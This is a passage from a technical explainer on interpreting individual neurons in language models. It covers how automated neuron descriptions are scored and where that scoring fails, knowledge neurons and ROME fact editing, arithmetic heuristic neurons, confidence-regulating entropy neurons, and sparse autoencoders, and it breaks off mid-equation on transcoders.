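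The average score was only 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counter-examples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

A bad description can also get a high score. Suppose the months neuron actually fires only on "April", and the simulator predicts 10 for every month and 0 for everything else.

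| Test tokens | Real activations | Predicted activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, river, code | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| April, May, river, code | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0.58 |

The description gets a perfect score unless the test includes a month other than April. OpenAI's test used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If 2% of excerpts contain such a month, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is only about 10%.

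*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such errors were common. The researchers picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description.

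Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not fire in about a third of the cases where their descriptions predicted they would. Recall was 0.50, meaning that half of their activations were on text the descriptions did not cover. F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as firing on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, described as firing on colour words, fired on "violet" but not on "magenta".

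Descriptions assigned to random neurons had an average F1 of 0, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain information. But among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and GPT-4's score was −0.1. Above 0.8, a higher score barely predicted how well a description would do on the stricter test.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "time expressions, specifically months", it's unclear whether firing on "Tuesday" counts for or against it. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

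### From descriptions to causes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identified neurons that the model uses. They used activation patching to copy the chosen neurons' activations from one prompt, such as "The year after 2000 is", into another, such as "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons encode the year, the model should now output 2001.

They applied this method to groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones, though neurons related to numbers did. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. They found no task on which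 changing a single neuron was enough.

A neuron could detect months perfectly and still fail this test, because the task requires knowing which month it is. If the neuron fired equally on all twelve months, it would have the same activation after "April" and after "September", so swapping the two values would change nothing. The negative result therefore counts against using the descriptions to find where a model stores specific values, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons have no causal role at all.

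Single neurons can have large effects, as with the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large and the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. In both cases, researchers searched for a neuron tied to a particular behaviour or subject instead of starting from a general description of each neuron.

### Better explainers and newer scores

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They improved the descriptions mainly by generating more of them and keeping the best. The model's neurons are gated, so the researchers described each one's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron's strongest negative activations were on places in the Pacific Northwest, and its strongest positive ones included mentions of the east coast.

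For each sign of a neuron's activation, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions from different selections of top-activating examples. A smaller model, trained to simulate neurons, then scored them. Writing several candidates helps because their scores can vary widely. Of five candidates for one neuron, four were vague and scored between 0.01 and 0.28, while the fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86. The researchers also trained the model that wrote the descriptions on the best ones from an earlier round, so that it needed fewer attempts. The process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

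On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise a description after seeing its score. When the simulator was a Llama model without special training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the scores depended heavily on the simulator, although the ranking stayed the same. OpenAI's average of 0.151 came from a different model, different texts and a different simulator, so the rise to 0.61 doesn't reflect better explanations alone.

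Choi and colleagues took 20 of their 25 test excerpts per neuron from the text that activated it most strongly. They warn that a trained simulator may learn connections between descriptions and activations that no human reader would make, and so give high scores to descriptions that people can't use. They also found neurons labelled "bible" that fired on text unrelated to the Bible.

Later systems have extended the approach. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to explain polysemantic neurons, but still scores the explanations by correlation. *ADAG* (2026) gives each cluster of neurons two descriptions, one of the input tokens that activate it and one of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It tests the output description by having a language model use it to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly a neuron will promote or suppress possible continuations.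 Describing outputs addresses a limitation OpenAI had acknowledged in its own descriptions, which covered only what makes a neuron fire.

Scoring also takes less compute than it used to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five alternatives to simulation, including one that scores a description of the effects of changing a unit's activation. Two others have a language model answer yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the model predicts whether a text contains a token that activates the unit. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the marked tokens in a text activate the unit.

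Researchers mostly use these newer scores for the units of sparse autoencoders, and the numbers are often higher than those for neurons. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports an average of 0.839 for one widely used autoencoder. This figure can't be compared with a correlation of 0.61, because random guessing scores 0.5 on yes-or-no questions when the two answers are equally common, but gives a correlation of about 0. The later section on neurons and learned features covers comparisons that use the same measure for both.

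The newer scores are repeatable. When Chanin ran the same test five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.004. But Chanin could not check the score against known features, because the artificial data used for such checks contain no natural-language concepts. The way test items are built may also contain clues to the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines these structural shortcuts, using material that includes 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons.

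### Good scores without any learning

If a high score shows that a method has found something the model learned, the score should drop sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and of several altered versions:

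- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors for the vocabulary
- a control version that received a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if it was the same token.

A language model described 100 units from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Fuzzing could therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it could not reliably distinguish learned structure from structure that a random network passes on from its input.

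The descriptions for the random networks may well be accurate. In every version except the control, "April" enters the model as the same vector each time. Random layers transform that vector but don't necessarily make it hard to recognize, so an autoencoder can still find a unit that fires on "April". The description "fires on April" predicts that unit's activations very well, even though the network has learned nothing about months. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make their input look sparser than it is. Their small artificial experiments gave some support to both explanations but didn't show which matters more in transformers.

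A simple measure did reveal a difference. For each unit, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the unit's total activation on token $t$, in its top-activating examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A unit that fires only on "April" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on twelve month names, each a single token, has an entropy of $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomized models, whose units did not become more complex with depth. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a unit is, because twelve unrelated words would give the same 2.5 as twelve months.

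Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from randomized models and report measures of abstractness along with explanation scores. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models. They tested autoencoder units, not neurons, so their results don't show how individual neurons in a randomized transformer would score.

Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues could tell the two apart by their explanation scores. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts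 are often tied to rare words, whereas an important chess pattern need not be rare.

A related control keeps the trained model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each unit a random output direction and let training change it only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the original at 0.8 or more. When the descriptions of these units were used to predict whether a text would activate them, the predictions were correct 87% of the time, compared with 90% for normal autoencoders.

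This limit still left the units considerable room to learn, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point. In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random input weights completely. Only about 30% of the units then scored above 0.7, though that is still a substantial share for units whose input directions came from chance.

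The most useful comparison for the months neuron would be another neuron, or a random direction, whose description was found through the same search. A high score for "fires on April" would be easier to reproduce with random weights than evidence that the neuron responds to different month names, distinguishes "May" from "may" and selectively affects the model's predictions about months.

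## What part do neurons play in recalling facts, doing arithmetic and setting confidence?

Feed-forward neurons play a causal role in recalling facts, doing arithmetic and setting confidence, but a single neuron rarely represents a single fact or sum. Recalling a fact seems to involve many neurons across several layers. In arithmetic, many neurons each track a rough property of the sum, and their contributions add up to the answer. Some neurons in the last layer change how confident a model is with little effect on which tokens it favours.

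### Knowledge neurons

If neurons work like entries in a memory, a fact might depend on only a few of them. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in a version of BERT with 12 blocks and 3,072 neurons per layer. They gave the model fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin".

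Their measure, called integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $\bar a$ in 20 small steps. At each step it records how sensitive the answer is to the neuron, and then it adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar a \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a)}{\partial a}\, d\alpha .$$

$P(z)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at $z$. Because only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar a) - P(0)$, which is how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron's activation were set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.15.

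A neuron could score well because it responds to a word in the prompt or to the prompt's grammar. To screen out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only the neurons that recurred in a large share of the phrasings, with an initial threshold of 70%.

For 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The researchers adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the low number is not itself a finding. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two of different kinds shared 0.09. Some of the neurons for "Dublin" may therefore have more to do with capitals in general than with Ireland.

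Silencing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some drop is expected because the method selects neurons whose removal hurts the answer. The increase from doubling is better evidence because the selection doesn't guarantee it.

The neurons also responded to new text from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. Because the two groups also differ in which words were blanked out, the neurons may partly respond to the kind of word that is missing, such as the name of a city, as well as to the fact itself.

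Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts in BERT by subtracting the old answer's vector from the output weights of the fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

### Tracing and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied models that write text from left to right, and looked for important layers and positions instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

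1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one part of the saved computation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

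"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2 by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restoring parts of the model's internal state to their noise-free values. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention output had the larger effect.

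Meng and colleagues concluded that when a model processes a subject's name, its middle feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by rewriting the output weights of one layer. Let $k$ be the list of all the layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name, and let $W$ be the output weights, arranged so that the layer's output is $Wk$. The researchers first search for an output $v$ that would make the model give the new answer. They then make the layer produce it:

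$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For another subject, the output changes in proportion to how much its activations resemble $k$. If we ignore $C$ and the edited subject has activations $k = (2, 1, 0)$, a subject with activations $(0, 0, 3)$ is unaffected, while one with $(2, 0, 0)$ receives 80% of the change. The edit therefore depends on a pattern across the whole layer, as Meng and colleagues stress when they contrast their view with the neuron-by-neuron one.

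They tested the edits on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit should make the false answer more likely than the true one, carry over to other phrasings, and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on these three tests, so a method can't make up for failing one by doing well on the others. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2.

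| Method | New answer preferred | In other phrasings | Similar subjects unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than making no edit, but Dai and colleagues designed that method for BERT, and it may not suit GPT-2. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits generalized best when applied to middle layers at the last token of the subject, the location they had identified by tracing. They took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

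### Does an edit show where a fact was?

This agreement held for averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also held for individual facts, using 652 that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

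Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work best. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason tracing explained so little. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

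Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, which would explain why edits work in many places. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that a change in one layer can override information that the model builds up in others. They credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, but in their view it reveals where the model carries information rather than where someone can best change it. So a successful edit, including an edit of knowledge neurons, is weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

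### Facts, grammar and word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" (neuron 2096 in layer 10) and another shared by "these" and "those" (neuron 1094 in layer 9). Suppressing these neurons also shifted the probabilities of other words that express number.

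Niu and colleagues could trace grammatical number to a few neurons as easily as a fact such as a country's capital. Editing those neurons shifted BERT's word probabilities but seldom changed which word it preferred. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which people can often interpret but which aren't knowledge.

Part of their case is that a successful edit should carry over to other wordings of the same fact. A model that has really learned that the capital of Canada is Rome should also output that Rome is the capital of Canada, and one that has learned something new about what cures a toothache should apply it to tooth pain too. The editing method ROME failed both kinds of test.

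Dai and colleagues designed their filter to remove neurons that respond to grammar by keeping only those shared across different phrasings of a fact, which have little wording in common. Niu and colleagues used the method to find grammar neurons, which shows that it works for grammar too, but not that the neurons found for facts are really grammar neurons. A stricter filter could require a neuron to matter in several languages. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) uses attribution scores in this way to look for language-independent knowledge neurons.

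As for symmetry, Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in only one direction. A phone book sorted by name still stores phone numbers, even though it doesn't help you find out whose number you have. The failed tests are therefore stronger evidence against calling the contents "knowledge" than against the claim that these layers store associations.

### Why looking up a name takes many neurons

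In its 2023 "Fact Finding" posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how feed-forward layers get from a name to a fact. They studied how a language model recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the task to five feed-forward layers whose input is the sum of two vectors, one for each token. These layers alone gave the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

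The simplest design would have neurons that recognize a whole name and add everything the model knows about that person. Each of these neurons would fire only if both names are present, like the ReLU neuron described earlier that needs both British text and the word "the". The team tested three predictions of this design, and all failed:

- The five layers should work independently of one another, but blocking the connections between them clearly hurt performance.
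- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing each neuron were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another. The only exception was a pair of years.
- The neurons that affect the answer should combine the two names themselves. For the typical neuron, only about 23% of the combining happened in its own activation function, and earlier layers had done the rest.

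A model might need more than one step because a single neuron that sums its inputs can't always tell correct full names from mixed-up ones. Suppose a "basketball" neuron receives an input of $M$ from "Michael", $J$ from "Jordan", $T$ from "Tim" and $D$ from "Duncan", and fires when the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To fire on both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", it needs $M + J > \theta$ and $T + D > \theta$. Adding these gives $(M + D) + (T + J) > 2\theta$, so the neuron must also fire on at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan".

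The team's alternative was "hash and lookup". Early layers would scramble each pair of tokens into a vector unlike any other pair's, and later layers would map these vectors to sports. The evidence was mixed. The layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the structure of a simple sum, as the idea predicts. But a classifier could already recover some information about the sport from the early layers, which pure scrambling would not allow. The researchers said they had mostly failed to explain the whole computation.

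One neuron had a recognizable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, but the model still had other ways of getting the answer. The neuron also fired on "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it probably didn't respond only to baseball.

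The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B seems closer to the design the team rejected, because activating it helped the model answer different questions about one person. The two findings come from different models and may also describe different steps in recalling a fact. One early neuron could identify a famous person, and different neurons in later layers could then supply each fact.

### Routing in the last layer of GPT-2

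*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) argues that some supposed knowledge neurons don't store facts. The paper examines the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and classifies 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as "routing" neurons, which adjust the prediction depending on how predictable the text is. Five of them nearly always fire together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". Another ten mainly suppress wrong candidates.

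Balogh then computed attribution scores for 20 factual prompts, following Dai and colleagues. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would not be expected if each stored a specific fact, such as the capital of France or the chemical symbol for gold.

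Zeroing the top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the correct answer, by 8 percentage points on average. This is puzzling, because zeroing a neuron with a high attribution score should lower that probability. Either the neurons behave differently when zeroed together, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores.

Balogh's result gives good reason to distrust attribution scores in the last layer, but it doesn't refute the earlier work. In BERT, neurons for unrelated facts hardly overlapped, so they can't mostly have been general-purpose neurons like the ones Balogh found. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. The study also covers only the last layer of one small model, and by that layer the model has usually assembled a set of good candidates. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that middle layers promote correct facts. Meng and colleagues edited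 those middle layers, so the experiment didn't test Balogh's suggestion that ROME changes routing rather than stored facts.

### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic is easier to study than facts because researchers can test every combination of inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models solve arithmetic problems neither with a general method nor from memory. Their main model was Llama-3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it can answer a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" with a single prediction.

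Activation patching identified the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 on, a simple classifier can read the answer from the residual stream at that position, and the only parts that matter are the feed-forward layers.

Few neurons in those layers matter for any one operation. The researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the others at their average activations. This preserved most of the model's performance, measured as the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. That measure is more forgiving than accuracy, which gives no credit when the correct answer's logit is 98% of the highest. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for the other three.

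To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed clear patterns:

- **Range.** The neuron fires when one of the numbers or the result is in a certain interval.
- **Remainder.** It fires when a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 8 after division by 10.
- **Digit pattern.** It fires on numbers whose digits fit a template.
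- **Identical numbers.** It fires when the two numbers are the same.

Neurons that respond to both numbers in an arithmetic problem often raise the logits of the matching results directly. Those that respond to only one number tend to pass information to later layers.

The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. One of the neurons that fire on this prompt, number 12439 in layer 24, responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Suppose two other neurons also fire, one for results that end in 8 and one for results between 140 and 160, and each neuron adds 2 to the logits of all the numbers that fit. These two additional neurons and the increase of 2 are invented.

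| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 157 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **158** | 2 | 2 | 2 | **6** |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

158 is the only number that fits all three rules, although no single neuron picks it out. Its lead of 2 makes it about seven times as likely as any other candidate in the table. If the neuron for the last digit failed to fire, all the numbers from 150 to 160 would tie, so this mechanism can produce answers that are close but wrong.

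Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work independently and in no particular order. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. It accepted a match if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. The matches cover only arithmetic prompts, so the same neurons may respond to unrelated things in ordinary text.

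Other accounts of how models do arithmetic include one in which they represent numbers as points on circles or waves. That account may be partly compatible with the heuristics, since a neuron that fires on every tenth number also follows a repeating pattern. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Llama-3-8B correctly answers 75% of 2,520 multiplications when they are written in symbols, 97% when they are written as Python code, and 65% when they are written as word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) examines whether the model uses different neurons for each format. The researchers ranked the neurons in three Llama-3 models separately for each format and compared the lists.

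The lists overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests a shared core. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved almost all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, once the shared set was large enough. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

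The researchers then looked at arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

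Naganna and colleagues infer that the model fails because it puts the shared neurons in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons. Transferring the activations gives strong evidence that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every format, but weaker evidence about what went wrong. The copied activations come from a run that had already solved the same sum, so they carry its answer. The original failure could have occurred earlier, for example if attention did not bring the right numbers to the last position.

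Most of the neurons that are important in all three formats do not follow exactly the same rules in each. A neuron can have several labels, such as "result range" and "remainder". On average, 64% of all the labels a neuron received in any format applied in all three, but only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same labels throughout. That share ranged from 20% for multiplication to 54% for addition.

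### Neurons that set confidence

A model can make the same prediction with more or less confidence. It might give " Paris" a probability of 95%, or give it 30% and divide the rest among many other tokens. Entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, is higher in the second case because the model is less certain.

Gurnee and colleagues came across neurons that control the model's confidence while examining the largest weights in GPT-2 Medium. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. But neuron 945 in the last layer had some of the largest output weights in the model and almost no direct effect on which tokens the model predicts. When they fixed its activation at high values, the entropy of the model's predictions rose, meaning the model became less confident, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron with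 nearly opposite output weights that lowered entropy. As they pointed out, fixing a neuron's activation doesn't show how the model normally uses it.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these "entropy neurons" work. The final vector in GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in that space have almost no effect on the unembedding matrix's output. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so they make the vector longer while barely changing the parts that affect the logits. But the model normalizes the vector before it computes the logits, and the longer the vector is, the more normalization shrinks all of it, including those parts.

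Suppose, for example, that the final vector has three coordinates, and the first two are the scores for tokens A and B. The normalization divides the vector by its length, and the unembedding matrix then multiplies the two scores by 10 and the third coordinate by 0.

| | Final vector | Length | Logits of A and B | Probabilities of A and B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 8.0, 6.0 | 88%, 12% | 0.37 |
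| Neuron adds (0, 0, 12) | (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 3.1, 2.3 | 68%, 32% | 0.62 |

The neuron adds nothing to either score, and A is still the top prediction. But the gap between the logits shrinks from 2 to about 0.8, so the model is less confident.

To check that real neurons work like this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the normalization's scaling factor at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some of them. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

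Lowering confidence reduces a model's average loss when the model would otherwise be overconfident. Suppose a model gives its top token 99% probability in situations where that token is correct only 90% of the time, and only one other token is possible. Its average loss is $-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47$. If it lowers the top token's probability to 90%, the average loss falls to about 0.33, because the large drop in loss when the token is wrong outweighs the small increase when it is correct.

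Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small makes the model less confident by raising the entropy of its next-token predictions. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the repetition, the model can predict the next token by copying, so it becomes very confident, and neuron 2378 becomes more active. When the researchers stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first reading, entropy during the repetition fell by up to 70%. The activation also dropped when they disabled the attention heads that detect repetition, so the neuron seems to respond to a signal from those heads.

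Another group, which they call token frequency neurons, lowers confidence in a different way. When a model is very unsure, its predictions resemble the overall frequency distribution of tokens in text. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from that distribution by changing the logits directly. In Pythia-410M, neuron 417 in the last layer moves it closer by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers conclude that this model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

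### Important neurons without a topic

Four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are also among Balogh's 27 routing neurons. Neuron 2910 had a high attribution score for at least 16 of Balogh's 20 facts. This makes sense if it regulates confidence, because it then changes the probability of whatever answer the model is about to give. A search for neurons that affect "Paris" would find it, as would a search for "Jupiter". Keeping only neurons that matter across different phrasings of a fact would not exclude it. Comparing unrelated facts, as Dai and colleagues did in BERT, is a better way to detect such neurons.

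It might also explain why the correct answers became more likely when Balogh removed the top-scoring neurons. If some of those neurons were lowering the model's confidence, removing them would raise the probability of its top prediction, which is often the correct answer.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish neurons that represent a feature from neurons that carry out an action, which they compare to motor neurons. Entropy neurons belong to the second group. The texts that activate them most strongly share no topic, and their output weights favour no meaningful set of tokens, so a description based on either would miss what they do. Arithmetic neurons are easier to describe, but they respond to a condition on a calculation, such as "the result is between 150 and 180", rather than to the topic of the text. The baseball neuron comes closest to having a topic, but it is only one of many contributors.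 How much a neuron affects the output needs to be tested separately from how easily a person can name what it responds to.

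## Are neurons or learned features the better unit for explaining a model?

The better unit depends on the layer and on what one wants to explain. In the later layers of recent models, strongly active neurons are about as easy to label as learned features, and a few hundred neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a simple task. Learned features work better for specific things such as word pairs, for weaker activations, and in early layers. It is less clear how many learned features belong to the model and how many are products of the added network that finds them.

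### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer's features are in superposition, each one is a pattern over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to find such patterns. It converts the layer's activations into those of a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once, and then uses those few to approximate the original activations. Researchers call these units learned features.

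Let $a$ be the list of a layer's neuron activations on one token. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d,$$

and training minimizes

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The list $f$ holds the activations of the units, and each column of $W_d$ is the pattern over neurons that one unit represents. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat a$. The second penalizes activity in the units, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The columns of $W_d$ all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

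For example, take a layer with two neurons and three features that never occur together. Neuron 1 fires on LaTeX and phone numbers, and neuron 2 fires on river names and phone numbers. An autoencoder with three units can separate them:

| Text | Neurons | Unit A: weights (1, −1) | Unit B: weights (−1, 1) | Unit C: weights (2.41, 2.41), bias −2.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
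| River name | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Phone number | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron has two meanings, while each unit has one. The network uses unit C only because of the activity penalty. It could also rebuild (0.71, 0.71) from the patterns of A and B, but that would take a total activation of 1.41, compared with 1 for unit C.

### How a transcoder differs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. It doesn't explain how the feed-forward layer computed them. A transcoder imitates the layer itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

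$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with the loss

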